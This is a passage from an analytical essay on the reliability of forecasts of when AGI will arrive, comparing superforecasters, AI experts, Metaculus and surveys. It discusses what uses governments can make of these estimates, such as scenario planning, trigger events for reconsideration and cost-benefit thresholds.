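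Forecasters may also expect AI to pass a test early because they think the test is easy. When LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, the superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many who expected an early win also thought it would mean little, partly because the benchmark has so many questions on weather, sports and finance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the benchmark, but the panelists' written reasons support its account.

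Accuracy on forecasts of a year or two may not carry over to AGI. In the tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. Those questions were about risks rather than dates, but in both cases forecasters have had no similar event to practise on. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also finds only limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

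Superforecasters' long-range answers don't always fit together, and a single percentage means little without the exact question. During the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey afterwards, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. These figures don't plainly contradict each other, because the later survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, and more people answered it.

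The first direct test comes in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and the AI experts gave 9%, though there were only five of them. If he does, both groups will have done very badly, with Brier scores on that question of about 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, and the result will be almost no evidence of which group understood AI better.

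Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more believable because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They describe these methods as independent, but the people using them read each other's work. Hadshar quotes teams in the tournament citing Cotra's model, the Metaculus date and AI Impacts' survey as reasons for their AGI forecasts. One team thought it might be wise to defer to such sources. A mistake in one forecast can therefore spread to others.

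### Uses the numbers can support

Alexander doesn't think it would be more honest to replace all these forecasts with "we don't know". Even the poor 2022 predictions had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI managed the tasks, and almost everyone can say that AGI is more likely to be 20 years away than 20 seconds or 20,000 years. He also worries that people cheat by treating uncertainty as support for their own view. Someone who hopes AGI is far off will hear "we don't know that it's soon" and conclude that it must be late, and someone who expects it soon will make the opposite mistake.

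He is right that a bad forecast can be better than an unstated guess, but his own forecast shows how quickly one can go out of date. In June 2023 he estimated that AI able to do anything humans can do would most likely arrive in 10 to 40 years, between 2033 and 2063. Metaculus's median for its harder question is now 2030, and Lifland and colleagues think AGI is about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. These are two of the best-known forecasts, and both dates fall before his thirty-year range, though they are for easier milestones than his.

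Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures rather than argue about the most likely year, as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Governments can also wait for different evidence before making different decisions, since safety measures should depend on what AI can do, while help for workers can depend on what actually happens to jobs.

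They also want governments to choose in advance the events that would make them reconsider. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own count, so the second trigger may not be far off. ("Leading" research and automating it may not be the same thing, which is a good reason to define a trigger carefully before anything sets it off.)

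A government preparing for both early and late scenarios still needs probabilities to decide how to divide a limited budget between them. Forecasts would also be more useful if they were conditional on policy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a minister who knows that some event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular law would raise or lower that chance.

For some decisions, though, the existing estimates are good enough. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting if AGI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2039. LEAP's experts put that chance at about 20%. Even for FAOL, which is much harder, AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2037. The measure is worth adopting even on the most cautious figures available, so nobody has to settle which group is right. The same figures are a reason to avoid any plan that would fail completely if AGI arrived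 in the 2030s, and any plan that would fail completely if it didn't.

The estimates cannot support a decision that depends on a particular year, such as whether to start a ten-year research programme now or in 2029. An earlier, later or more precise date also does not show that the group that gave it is right. A difference of three years, such as that between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, is much smaller than the changes in estimates that rewording a question or a single new model has produced.
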